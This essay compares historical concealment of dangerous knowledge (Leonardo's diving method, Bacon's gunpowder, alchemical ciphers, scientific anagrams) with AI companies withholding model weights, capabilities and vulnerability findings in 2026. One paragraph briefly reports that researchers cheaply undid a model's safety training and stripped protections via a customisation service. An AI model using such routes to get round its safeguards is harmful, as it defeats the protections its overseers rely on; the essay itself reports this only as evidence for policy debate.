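# What historical concealment of dangerous recipes teaches about withholding AI capabilities

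## What can be withheld, and three questions to ask of any secret

Concealment of dangerous knowledge means keeping all or part of a discovery from people who might do harm with it. Alchemists, craftsmen, scientists and governments have done this for centuries, sometimes because they feared what others would do and often for money, reputation or an advantage in war. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too. An AI company practises capability withholding when it keeps back a model, one of the model's abilities, the way it trained the model or something the model found, for fear of misuse.

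In a list of topics on swimming and diving in *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, Leonardo mentions a method of staying under water for a long time but refuses to describe it "by reason of the evil nature of men", who would use it to sink ships with their crews. The Leonardo scholars Vezzosi and Sabato date the note to around 1506. Leonardo saw no danger in sharing a different device, a breathing tube whose mouth floats on the surface, presumably because the float would give the diver away.

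On 5 December 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies advised the public to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that rests on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. They did not publish how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. But in July, Anthropic had openly described an attack that its researchers had developed using a model, Claude Mythos Preview. The attack weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and put no system in use at risk.

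### AI models and their weights

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an answer or a series of actions on a computer. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. During training, thousands of specialised chips run the model on many examples, measure how far off its output is, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and powerful enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status as more capable ones are built.

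A company can release a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, or keep the model closed and have customers send requests to its servers, where it can refuse or record requests and close accounts. This matters for safety because most models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and someone with the weights can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another did something similar with only about a hundred examples. A third removed the protections from a closed model through its owner's customisation service, so withholding the weights is not a perfect barrier. But the owner of a closed model can shut down such a service, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

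### The layers of a secret

Leonardo and the two AI companies each disclosed one part of a discovery and withheld the rest. Testimony that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme to build the atomic bomb, gave to Congress in October 1945 helps show which parts can be withheld. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter by the government classifier Arvin Quist, reproduces it. Groves said that some of the bomb's so-called secrets were established scientific facts and not secret at all. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, which another nation could work out with enough money, labour and time; this was "merely a case of relative speed". He thought the largest category was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect anyone else to acquire soon.

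Quist adds materials and notes that secrecy protects only facts and methods. To keep skills and strategic materials from an adversary, a government needs other tools, such as export controls. Counting the finished product, there are five layers, and each has a counterpart in frontier AI.

| Layer | What it is | Counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of existence | Knowing that a thing is possible, or that someone has done it, without knowing how | An announced ability |
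| Method | The instructions for making or doing it | The training method |
| Tacit knowledge | Skill that people learn by practice or from a practitioner, and that written instructions do not convey | The skill of a company's staff |
| Materials | The physical things that the method requires | Computing power |
| Finished product | The thing itself | The weights |

Access through a company's servers fits none of these rows. Customers can use the model without getting a copy of it. Still, every answer leaks something, because a rival can train another model on the answers to give it some of the same abilities. Engineers call this distillation.

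A finding made by a model is odder still, because it has its own layers of secrecy in addition to the model's. The companies announced that the December 2026 weaknesses existed but kept the method secret. Anyone who stole the models' weights could presumably use them to find the weaknesses again, so it makes sense that the companies tightened security around their most capable models as well as restricting access to the findings.

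Showing the top layer can give away some of what lies beneath. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be enough for a capable developer to work out the details. Even showing that something is possible can encourage others to try. An attention hazard arises because someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible routes, and pointing out a promising one shortens the search even if every fact about it is already in print. Clumsy concealment can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir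 that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge or offer a rule for when to keep quiet.

Governments have long worried about what small disclosures reveal. Galison (2004) notes in *Removing Knowledge*, a study of American classification, that the United States kept even the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably because the price hinted at how the government made the uranium. The Defense Department advises classifiers that hiding even the government's interest in a subject may bring an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI may have withheld their dates for a similar reason, since a date would help an outsider guess which model had made the discovery, and so how strong a model the job requires.

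### Three questions

We can ask three questions of any secret: how long did it last, who was kept out, and did keeping it change who had power?

The lifetime of a secret runs from its discovery until people outside the chosen circle can use it. It can end through a leak, a theft, or independent rediscovery, when outsiders find the same thing by their own work. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a Senate committee in 1946 why only some secrets can be rediscovered. Nobody can find out a number he has thought of and told to no one, but if he keeps quiet about how much uranium a bomb needs, other people can measure it for themselves. Quist calls these subjective and objective secrets. The date of an invasion is a subjective secret, which is short, arbitrary, easy to steal, and worthless once the troops land. An objective secret is a fact of nature. It takes volumes to write down and training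 to understand, but it never changes, and anyone who asks the right question can get the answer.

A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is about as objective as a secret can be. Model weights are a hybrid, because no rival will arrive at the same numbers by research, but a rival can train a different set that does the same things. Anyone who wants the exact weights has to steal them. The late 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an idea of how long it takes to train an equivalent set. It put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That estimate covers general ability, and a single well-guarded skill could stay exclusive for longer.

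Secrecy rarely keeps everyone out equally. It may stop unskilled people but hardly slow a rival state. Even that can be useful, because a typical criminal or terrorist is "no mastermind" and may miss a step that looks obvious to an expert, according to a writer quoted in the incubator Nonlinear's digest of work on information hazards. Secrecy can also exclude the public. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist concedes that classification conflicts with citizens' right to know what their government is doing. Secrecy can even exclude the keeper's own staff, who may be unable to tell where a project is going wrong when they see only their own part of it.

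The question about power is the hardest, because a perfectly kept secret can still change nothing. Bostrom describes one way this might happen. If a country's secret weapons can never be more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's, inventing faster does not widen its lead. It only brings both countries sooner to weapons that make war more destructive.

Leonardo's method can be used to test all three questions. About 1620, more than a century after his note, the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel ran a working submarine on the Thames, according to *Cornelis Drebbel* (Ashworth, 2016). In September 1776, some 270 years after the note, an American sergeant, Ezra Lee, tried to fix a bomb to the hull of a British warship from a one-man submarine, and failed. American Battlefield Trust's *Bushnell's Turtle* records that Lee had only basic training and air for 30 minutes. It would be rash to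 credit Leonardo's silence with any of the delay before that attack, because nobody knows whether his method worked, and the men who came after him lacked air and practice far more than they lacked the idea.

His silence kept the secret from everyone, and it made no navy stronger or weaker. Drebbel's secrecy did clearer harm. He apparently had some way of freshening the air on board, and *Inventing the Submarine* counts this among the advances that later generations lost because he guarded them so closely.

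### Motives, and why they are hard to tell apart

People hide knowledge because they think it dangerous, because they can sell it, because they want the credit for having it first, or because it helps their side in war. The last is the official ground for state secrecy. Quist writes that a government must control information that gives the nation a significant advantage or would give one to its adversaries. One person can have several of these motives at once, or different ones at different ages. Vezzosi and Sabato point out that on a sheet from his youth, Leonardo planned to send divers to sink enemy ships by surprise, capture the commanders and collect a ransom, with a notarised contract to secure his half of the reward. His reason for secrecy on that sheet was "Do not teach and you alone will excel". He did not mention the fear of evil men that led him to keep the same subject secret in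 the later note.

Isaac Newton's letter of April 1676 about the chemist Robert Boyle, which The Newton Project has transcribed, is harder to interpret. Boyle had announced in print that he possessed a specially prepared mercury but had kept the preparation secret, and Newton approved. Newton doubted that the mercury itself was much use, but thought it might lead to something nobler that, if the alchemical writers were right, could not be made public without "immense dammage to the world". He recommended "high silence", and predicted that many people would be eager to know the recipe and would argue for publication by pointing to the good it might do. Newton was a practising alchemist with his own reasons to want such things kept among adepts, though his alarm may have been sincere.

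AI companies are in a similar position, with far more money at stake. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that field at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that business was growing fast while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. For such a company, an ability too dangerous to release is both a liability and an advertisement. A similar suspicion arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*,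 record that some researchers supported the decision, while one critic suggested it was either futile or a way of creating hype.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding something out of fear or self-interest, because both lead it to do the same thing. A company that worries about criminals keeps its weights on its own servers, and so does a company that wants to charge for every use. The proof that the danger is real is often what the company is hiding. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that in the first days of December 2026, before the joint statement, even security experts struggled to tell how serious the encryption warnings were, and cryptocurrencies plunged while investors guessed. Outsiders can learn more when a company acts against its commercial interest, for instance by turning away paying customers, or when it shows the hidden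 part to experts it does not employ. By that standard the joint statement is mixed evidence. The companies took their findings to the government promptly and are hurrying through a large overhaul of their own systems. But they also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which may well be true but also serves their interests.

### The case for withholding and the case for openness

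The argument for withholding starts from the fact that a secret can be published later but a publication can't be taken back, so it is better to wait when in doubt. Delay also gives defenders time. Computer security researchers customarily keep quiet about a flaw until a fix exists, and Whittlestone and Ovadya think that delayed or coordinated release of AI research could give defenders similar time to prepare. They add that these habits may be worth forming early if much more dangerous systems are coming.

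Whittlestone and Ovadya weigh this against two concerns. Closed research could hand control of AI to a few wealthy groups and nations, and someone else is likely to build and release the technology anyway. Ridenour made a similar argument after the war. Since nobody can hide a fact of nature for good, he wanted "security by achievement", which meant leaving the science open and trusting free discussion to keep the country ahead. Secrecy may also harm the organisation that practises it. One essay in Nonlinear's digest argues that closed projects lose outside criticism and become wasteful and corrupt, so gradually that the harm is hard to see. The digest's compiler, Corey Wood, objected that the essay gives no examples and that private firms keep their development work secret without obviously failing in this way. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43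 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI and found that they too disagree about the value of secrecy. One pair of authors argues that it damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

The industry has split over the same issue. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while the chipmaker NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face favour open weights. A US government review concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised building the capacity to monitor them.

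Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about how soon others would discover the secret on their own and whether defenders can finish their repairs first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. The secret therefore has to be kept for about six months to protect those systems, and longer to protect those of anyone who migrates more slowly.

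## Recipes written so that only some could read them

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not publish their method at all, alchemists often wrote theirs down and relied on difficult writing to keep the wrong readers from understanding it. Alchemy was the study of how substances change, and until about 1700 nobody drew a firm line between it and chemistry. Its most famous goal was the philosophers' stone, which alchemists believed could turn cheap metals into gold and, in some accounts, cure disease.

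### Cover names, riddles and missing steps

The most common device was the cover name, which historians call by the German word *Deckname*. A "green lion", for example, usually meant vitriol, a metal sulphate. Lang explains in *Situating ciphers among alchemical techniques of secrecy* that a cover name was normally based on a property shared by the substance and the thing it was named after, but that its meaning could change with the context, so a glossary was only partly helpful to a reader.

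In his laboratory notes for 29 April 1657, Robert Boyle wrote "copper" where he meant gold, presumably because these are the two coloured metals, and "tin" where he meant silver. He later corrected the words, revealing that what looked like a dull note about tinting tin was a recipe for turning silver into white gold. He left one of the four mentions of copper unchanged because there he did mean copper.

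Some writers used allegory to disguise a whole process as a story. In a 1505 poem by the Italian Giovanni Augurello, a lost traveller wins the Golden Fleece of Greek myth by tending a sheep in a cave for a long time. Historians read the story as directions for making the philosophers' stone.

The historian William Newman has described several other tricks. In syncope, the writer abbreviates a process so heavily that the reader has to supply what is missing. In parathesis, he uses so many synonyms for one substance that it looks like several. In dispersion, he scatters one process across different passages or even different books, and leaves signal words that let an attentive reader reassemble it.

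Some alchemists may have planted errors as well. Lang, Zotov and Piorko, in *Sources of Alchemical Cryptography*, describe cipher tables that look deliberately corrupted, so a reader would have to learn the correction elsewhere. They found ciphers and related devices in more than 110 manuscripts across ten countries. Most ciphers covered a line, a short block of text or a few words in a recipe, and whole pages of cipher were rare. Writers also used Hebrew script, shorthand and invented symbols.

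An alchemist could also limit the number of copies. Michael Maier had a book printed in 1609 and declared in it that he was publishing it as though he had not, since the very few copies would stay in private houses. He even put the date and place of printing into code.

### What happens in a modern laboratory

Newman and his fellow historian Lawrence Principe worked out which substances the cover names in such texts stood for, then carried out the recipes in a modern laboratory. As Lang recounts, much of what had been taken for nonsense turned out to be real chemistry. Many twentieth-century readers had doubted that the texts hid anything. Followers of the psychologist Carl Jung took the lions and dragons for products of the unconscious, and the writer Umberto Eco thought the alchemists' secret was empty.

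The Conversation's *Deciphering the Philosophers’ Stone* (2021), by three researchers who solved an alchemical cipher, explains that a chemist can reproduce many of the alchemists' processes, but that the instructions become too vague in the final stages, where the stone itself should appear. Some attempts do produce a blood-red glass, much like the stone alchemists described.

A recipe could contain both sound chemistry and a false promise, written in the same obscure language. An alchemist who followed it would see the early stages work, which gave him good reason to trust the rest. When the last stage failed, he couldn't tell whether the recipe was wrong or he had misread a cover name. The obscurity therefore made the false promise hard to disprove, while the sound chemistry would have worked just as well if described plainly.

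Writing obscurely also benefited alchemists. Lang quotes the historian Koen Vermeir, who argues that people built reputations by advertising a secret as widely as possible while controlling who could learn it. Writing riddles and solving other people's showed that an alchemist belonged to the tradition, and customers might take that as a sign that he could do the practical work. Some alchemists surely believed that their knowledge was dangerous, but a reader could not infer from the effort an alchemist put into secrecy that he knew anything dangerous, or even that he had any real knowledge to hide.

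### The Dee cipher

An unusually long alchemical cipher survives in a notebook that the English scholar John Dee shared with his son Arthur, who became physician to the Russian tsar. It is in Arthur's handwriting, is about 1,100 letters long, and has a Latin title meaning "Marrow of the Hermetic Philosophy". Sarah Lang and Megan Piorko presented it at a conference of cipher historians in 2021. Richard Bean sent them the solution less than a week after the conference papers went online.

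Giovan Battista Bellaso invented this type of cipher in the 1550s. The Dee version uses a 24-letter alphabet and a table of twelve ways to pair the letters in the first half with those in the second. The writer chooses a key phrase and repeats it alongside the message. Each letter of the key selects a pairing, and the writer replaces the corresponding letter of the message with its partner in that pairing. The same letter can therefore be encrypted in up to twelve ways, which defeats the usual method of looking for the most common symbol. People at the time thought such ciphers could not be broken.

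Bean, Lang and Piorko, in *Solving an Alchemical Cipher in a Shared Notebook*, first measured how often two letters picked at random from Dee's text were the same. The figure was 0.0436, compared with 1/24, or about 0.0417, for random text in a 24-letter alphabet. The difference is at least seven times the typical variation between random texts of that length, so the text contained a hidden message.

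The spaces between words helped the team break the cipher. For each long word, they looked for common Latin words that the cipher allowed and worked out which key letters each guess would require. When they read one word as *beneficio* and another as *mercurii*, both guesses required the same run of eight key letters, which could hardly be a coincidence. They joined fragments like this one, then had a computer extend them in whatever way gave the most plausible Latin, until they had a key of 45 letters.

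The key was a sentence about a new Jason carrying off the Golden Fleece, adapted from Augurello's poem. It was also the last sentence of the hidden text, and Arthur Dee had written it out on a nearby page. The codebreakers had been working from photographs of the cipher and its table, and did not connect the sentence on that page with the cipher until they had recovered the key.

The message is a 177-word Latin recipe for the philosophers' stone. It tells the reader to heat a sealed "egg" and watch the contents turn black, white and finally red, and it promises an elixir that will end poverty and sickness. The deciphered text still contains cover names, so breaking the cipher did not fully reveal the recipe. The recipe also seems to begin partway through the work. Lang suggests that the key may have been meant to direct the reader to Augurello's poem for what was missing.

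Arthur Dee may not have been able to read his own copy. The table in his notebook is off by one letter, so anyone who used it would get gibberish from the first word. Bean and colleagues think he copied all of it from somebody else. A second manuscript, now in Edinburgh and probably written by Patrick Ruthven around 1629, has a working table, a slightly wrong key and the Latin text unenciphered. It is archived with dated notes from someone who tried the process. At least one member of the circle could thus read the recipe almost from the start, though it gave him no gold. The cipher kept outsiders from reading it for almost four centuries.

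### Roger Bacon and gunpowder

John Dee also owned a copy of a letter by Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar and scholar, and a translator used that copy for the 1659 English edition. The letter discusses what nature and human skill could do without magic. It is the most famous case of a medieval scholar hiding a weapon, although the evidence for the usual account of how he hid it is weak.

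*Friar Bacon His Discovery of the Miracles of Art, Nature, and Magic*, the edition made from Dee's copy, openly states that an amount of prepared material no bigger than a thumb can make a terrible noise and flash, and that such means could overcome a city or an army. Bacon thus told every reader that the material existed and withheld only the method of making it.

Two chapters later he explains why wise men conceal things. He says ordinary people despise learning and don't know how to use it, and if they stumble on something valuable they abuse it "to the great damage and hurt of many men", in an older translation (Bacon, in *The Mirror of Alchimy*). He concludes that anyone who publishes a secret should write it so that even the learned struggle to understand it. He also thinks that sharing mysteries makes them less majestic, and compares it to offering lettuce to an ass that is content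 with thistles.

Bacon then lists seven ways of hiding meaning. A writer can use symbols and verses, or riddles and figures of speech. He can write only the consonants, mix letters from several alphabets, or invent letters. He can replace letters with geometrical figures whose meaning depends on the position of dots and marks. The seventh method is a kind of shorthand, which Bacon considers the most cunning. He warns his correspondent that he might have to use some of these methods himself, because his secrets are so great.

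That warning has encouraged people to look for a hidden recipe for gunpowder. Printed versions of the letter contain, near the end, a string of meaningless words that begins "Luru vopo vir can utriet". In *Gunpowder and Ammunition*, Hime (1904), a retired artillery officer, treated it as an anagram and rearranged the letters into Latin that gave the proportions of the mixture. Many later books repeated the story.

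Steele (1928), in *Luru Vopo Vir Can Utriet*, objected that the words appear in no manuscript. They first occur in an edition printed in Paris in 1542, whose editor had a poor manuscript and was apparently trying to reproduce writing he could not read. If Steele is right, Bacon did not write the anagram that Hime claimed to solve. Anagrams are also weak evidence, because someone who knows what he hopes to find can often rearrange the letters to fit. One manuscript in the British Library has different wording at this point, and an amateur study, *Translation of Roger Bacon’s Gunpowder Formula in the Harley Manuscript 3528*, argues that this wording is also a disguised recipe. The study concedes that Bacon's methods of disguise may not form a coherent system, which leaves much to the translator's judgment.

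Even if Bacon did hide the recipe, it is hard to find anyone he could have kept from using it. The *Wujing Zongyao*, a Chinese military manual, had included gunpowder recipes in 1044, about two centuries before he wrote. In a work he sent to the pope in 1267, Bacon himself mentioned a small exploding toy that children played with in many parts of the world. The *Book of Fires*, a Latin collection attributed to Marcus Graecus, gave recipes in plain language, and historians usually date the recipes to the last decades of the thirteenth century. By 1326 the government of Florence was ordering cannon and metal shot, and an English manuscript of about the same date pictures a gun.

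A cipher in one Latin letter could have stopped only a reader who had the letter, understood the rest of it, and had no other source for the recipe, such as another book, a traveller or a toy. The multitude that worried Bacon could not read Latin anyway, and a prince who wanted to destroy a city could hire someone who read it well. The anagram did not cause the decades of delay between the mixture and useful guns, which Europeans spent learning to make better powder and barrels.

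### Boyle, Newton and a mercury that grew warm

Robert Boyle argued in print for clear and open communication in chemistry but kept using codes in his own papers. He used simple letter ciphers, false names for substances, and sometimes invisible ink. Lang sees no great contradiction in this, because she thinks calls for openness were as much a part of the alchemists' public performance as vows of secrecy.

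Early in 1676, Boyle published an article on his special mercury in the *Philosophical Transactions*, which Henry Oldenburg edited as secretary of the Royal Society. He signed it with his initials reversed. Unlike ordinary mercury, Boyle's grew warm when he mixed it with powdered gold. Alchemists had long regarded such a mercury as a step towards the philosophers' stone. Boyle asked knowledgeable readers whether it would be wise to reveal the recipe.

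Newton answered that question in a letter to Oldenburg, where he pleaded for "high silence". He wanted Boyle to stay silent until Boyle knew how much the discovery mattered, either from his own experience or from the judgment of a true Hermetic philosopher, meaning a master of alchemy. Newton would have trusted such a person above everyone else, though he was not sure that any existed. His advice was cautious, but it made the claim very difficult to check, because the people best placed to find out that the mercury was harmless were the ordinary chemists from whom he wanted to keep it.

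The immense damage that Newton feared could never have happened, because gold is an element and no chemical process can make it from another metal. Yet Boyle was telling the truth about what he saw. Principe has prepared a mercury of this kind from seventeenth-century directions and heated it with gold in a sealed flask, where the mixture grew into a glittering metallic tree, much as the alchemists described. A chemist who saw that happen might reasonably have concluded that he was close to making gold.

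Boyle died at the end of 1691, and the next year Newton discussed the recipe with the philosopher John Locke, who had access to some of Boyle's papers. By then Newton was sceptical. He wrote that Boyle had had the recipe for at least twenty years, yet he could find no evidence that Boyle had tried it himself or got anyone else to try it successfully. Open publication might have exposed the recipe's failure much sooner, since dozens of chemists would have made the mercury and got no further.

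In this case secrecy did the world little harm, because there was no dangerous power to misuse and no great benefit to lose, though the alchemists lost years of work to it. Newton was about as well qualified as anyone alive, yet the danger that alarmed him was not real. Even an expert's sincere alarm is therefore weak evidence of a real danger if nobody outside a small circle can test it.

### What AI has done to old ciphers

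In the autumn of 2026, amateurs began solving historical ciphers at an unprecedented rate. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, an engineer named Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops, so any military value it had was gone within weeks. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

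Few of these solutions concern recipes, because historical ciphers come mostly from diplomacy and war. The unsolved items that Tomokiyo discussed earlier in the year on his website, Cryptiana (2026), included letters to and from the emperor Charles V. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reported in August that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a literary cipher about 370 years old within a day, after other frontier models had failed for months. *AI developed in Sweden decodes historical ciphers* (Aliyeva, 2026) describes one AI success that does involve recipes. A system from Stockholm University read the Borg cipher, a 400-page collection of medical recipes from the seventeenth century, in 28 minutes. The researchers chose this book to check their system's answers, because scholars had already deciphered it by hand.

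Tomokiyo expects a few ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little related material survives for a model to work with. The inscription on a bell that belonged to the emperor Rudolf II is so short that the historians who studied it could not tell whether it was a cipher. Cover names pose a different problem, since a model that recovers every letter of a recipe still has to work out what its author meant by "copper". According to *Using AI to Recall Forgotten Chemistry Knowledge*, a group at Bielefeld University is using AI on that problem too, and hopes to learn how much real chemistry the old recipes contain.

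The 1809 letter stayed secret for 217 years, but that is little evidence that its cipher was strong. The letter was in an online archive, and Church pointed out that historians could have broken the cipher by traditional methods but had more important things to do. He thought AI mostly contributed "persistence". The Dee cipher looked formidable, but it was broken in less than a week once its text was online and a capable person took an interest.

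Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the Napoleonic wars. Bacon advised making even learned readers work hard to uncover a secret, which assumes that learning is scarce and that most people without it will give up. A writer who hides a method that way today has to account for readers who can pay for both the learning and the patience.

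## Claiming a discovery while keeping it hidden

Readers could always suspect that an alchemist's riddle hid nothing. Seventeenth-century scientists had a related problem. An astronomer who announced a discovery at once might turn out to be wrong, or might help a rival take it further, but if he kept quiet, someone else could find the same thing and take the credit. Several scientists therefore described their discovery in a sentence and published its letters in a different order. When they were ready, they revealed the sentence and pointed to the date they had published the letters.

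### Anagrams

| Author | What the anagram hid | Anagram | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo Galilei | Saturn looks like three bodies | Summer 1610 | November 1610 |
| Galileo Galilei | Venus has phases like the Moon's | December 1610 | January 1611 |
| Christiaan Huygens | Saturn has a moon | 1655 | 1656 |
| Christiaan Huygens | Saturn has a ring | 1656 | 1659 |
| Robert Hooke | A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it | 1676 | 1678 |
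| Robert Hooke | The ideal arch is a hanging chain turned upside down | 1676 | 1705, after his death |
| Isaac Newton | The problem that his calculus solved | 1676 | 1687 |

None of these secrets was dangerous, and all four authors wanted to secure credit for their work. Galileo's first anagram reached Prague, where the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to solve it. Its 37 letters could be rearranged into a Latin sentence meaning that Galileo had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. His telescope was too weak to show Saturn's ring, which looked to him like a small body on either side. Kepler instead rearranged the letters into a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. His solution used every letter exactly once, though one of the words was barely Latin. Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877.

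The same 37 letters thus fitted two different discoveries. This ambiguity helped protect the secret, because a rival who found a sentence that fitted couldn't tell whether it was the right one. But the better an anagram hides a statement, the less it proves about what the author meant. A less honest man than Galileo could have waited to see which discovery was confirmed before saying which one he had meant.

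Six months after urging "high silence" on Boyle, Newton put his anagram in a letter for the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who was developing calculus independently. The solution only states a problem: given an equation containing quantities that change, find how fast they change, and the reverse. Leibniz published his own calculus in 1684, three years before Newton explained the anagram, and their followers quarrelled for decades over who had been first. The anagram was little help in settling the dispute, since it showed what Newton claimed he could do in 1676 but not how he did it.

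### Hashes and salts

A modern commitment does the same job with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text or file into a short, fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different one. The author publishes the string and keeps the statement private. When he later reveals the statement, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match.

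A good commitment is binding, meaning the author can't later produce a different statement that fits the same string. Such statements exist in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to find one. A commitment should also be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the statement from the string. Hash functions are very hard to run backwards, but an outsider can hash a guess and see whether the result matches, so how well the statement is hidden depends on how hard it is to guess.

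If an outsider can narrow the statement down to 2^40 plausible phrases, or about 1.1 trillion, a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The author can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the statement before hashing it and keeping the salt secret until the reveal. Even someone who has guessed the right phrase can't confirm it without also finding the salt. A 128-bit salt has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion a second would take one computer about 10^22 years, and a billion such computers about 10^13 years.

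In November 2026 a cryptocurrency executive, Charles Hoskinson, learned the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper on post-quantum cryptography. He posted a hash of the title on the social network X so that he could later prove he had known it. The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson recounts what followed in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026). Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The two posts were about ten hours apart, based on X's post numbers, which encode the time.

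Hoskinson can't have added a secret salt, or no guess would have matched. The title could be guessed despite being 16 words long because researchers build such titles from a small technical vocabulary, and rumours about the result were already circulating. Once DeBono had it, everyone knew what kind of mathematical problem the attack solved and that it needed a quantum computer. Anthropic announced the finding later that day and soon released the paper. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) links to it, and the file's name matches the guess. The slip ended Anthropic's secrecy only hours early, and Aaronson could not see why the company had waited at all, since the attack posed no imminent threat.

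### Anthropic's hashes of unpatched flaws

Anthropic had itself published hashes in April, for a different purpose. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and more than 99% of them were still unfixed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded that some of their claims would be hard for outsiders to verify. They published hashes of 15 documents, each a report of a flaw or a program that exploits one, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software’s maintainers.

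These hashes hide their contents much better than Hoskinson's did, because nobody is likely to guess a whole report or program character for character. But they prove little until Anthropic reveals the documents. Carlini and colleagues point out that, as far as a reader can tell, the files could be empty. In a copy of the post from 17 July, 101 days after publication, Anthropic still listed all 15 as bare hashes. That was consistent with the promise if the company had reported the flaws around the time of the post.

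Anthropic has since built a public ledger with one hash for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainers, and the name of the software and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects, and the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. It had published details of dozens, including flaws in Linux and LibreOffice.

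The security company VulnCheck called the ledger a meaningful first step but said the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. Five months into the project, VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which made the reveal dates misleading, and that its counts of fixed flaws did not match. The commitment dates can also mislead, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that Anthropic had a document by the day its hash first appeared in public, which matters if two people claim the same discovery.

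### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A commitment shows that someone has a file, but not that the file is any good. In March 2026, Google tried a tool that can show both.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and much of the traffic on the web. A user signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ordinary computers cannot practically work out the private key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. No such machine exists yet, so how urgently this cryptography needs replacing depends partly on how big and fast the machine would have to be.

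*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) lowered the estimate of the computing resources needed to break a key. One of its two designs needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. The most gate-efficient earlier design used about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Each logical qubit consists of many physical ones, and the paper estimates that the whole machine would need just under half a million physical qubits, compared with about nine million for that earlier design. A fast machine that had done half the work in advance could break a key in 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record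 a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

The team published these totals, its hardware assumptions and a long survey of which cryptocurrencies were at risk. It withheld the circuits, or detailed sequences of operations, for adding two points on an elliptic curve. The algorithm repeats that step 28 times, and it accounts for most of the computation.

Google's researchers had always published such designs in full, but now they judged that detailed plans could help an attacker, and that a normal embargo of a few months would not leave enough time to fix this kind of weakness. They still didn't want to stay silent, because people who overestimate how hard an attack would be may put off replacing their cryptography. They also couldn't ask readers to take the numbers on trust. A cryptocurrency's value depends on confidence, so a frightening estimate without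 evidence could do damage even if it was false.

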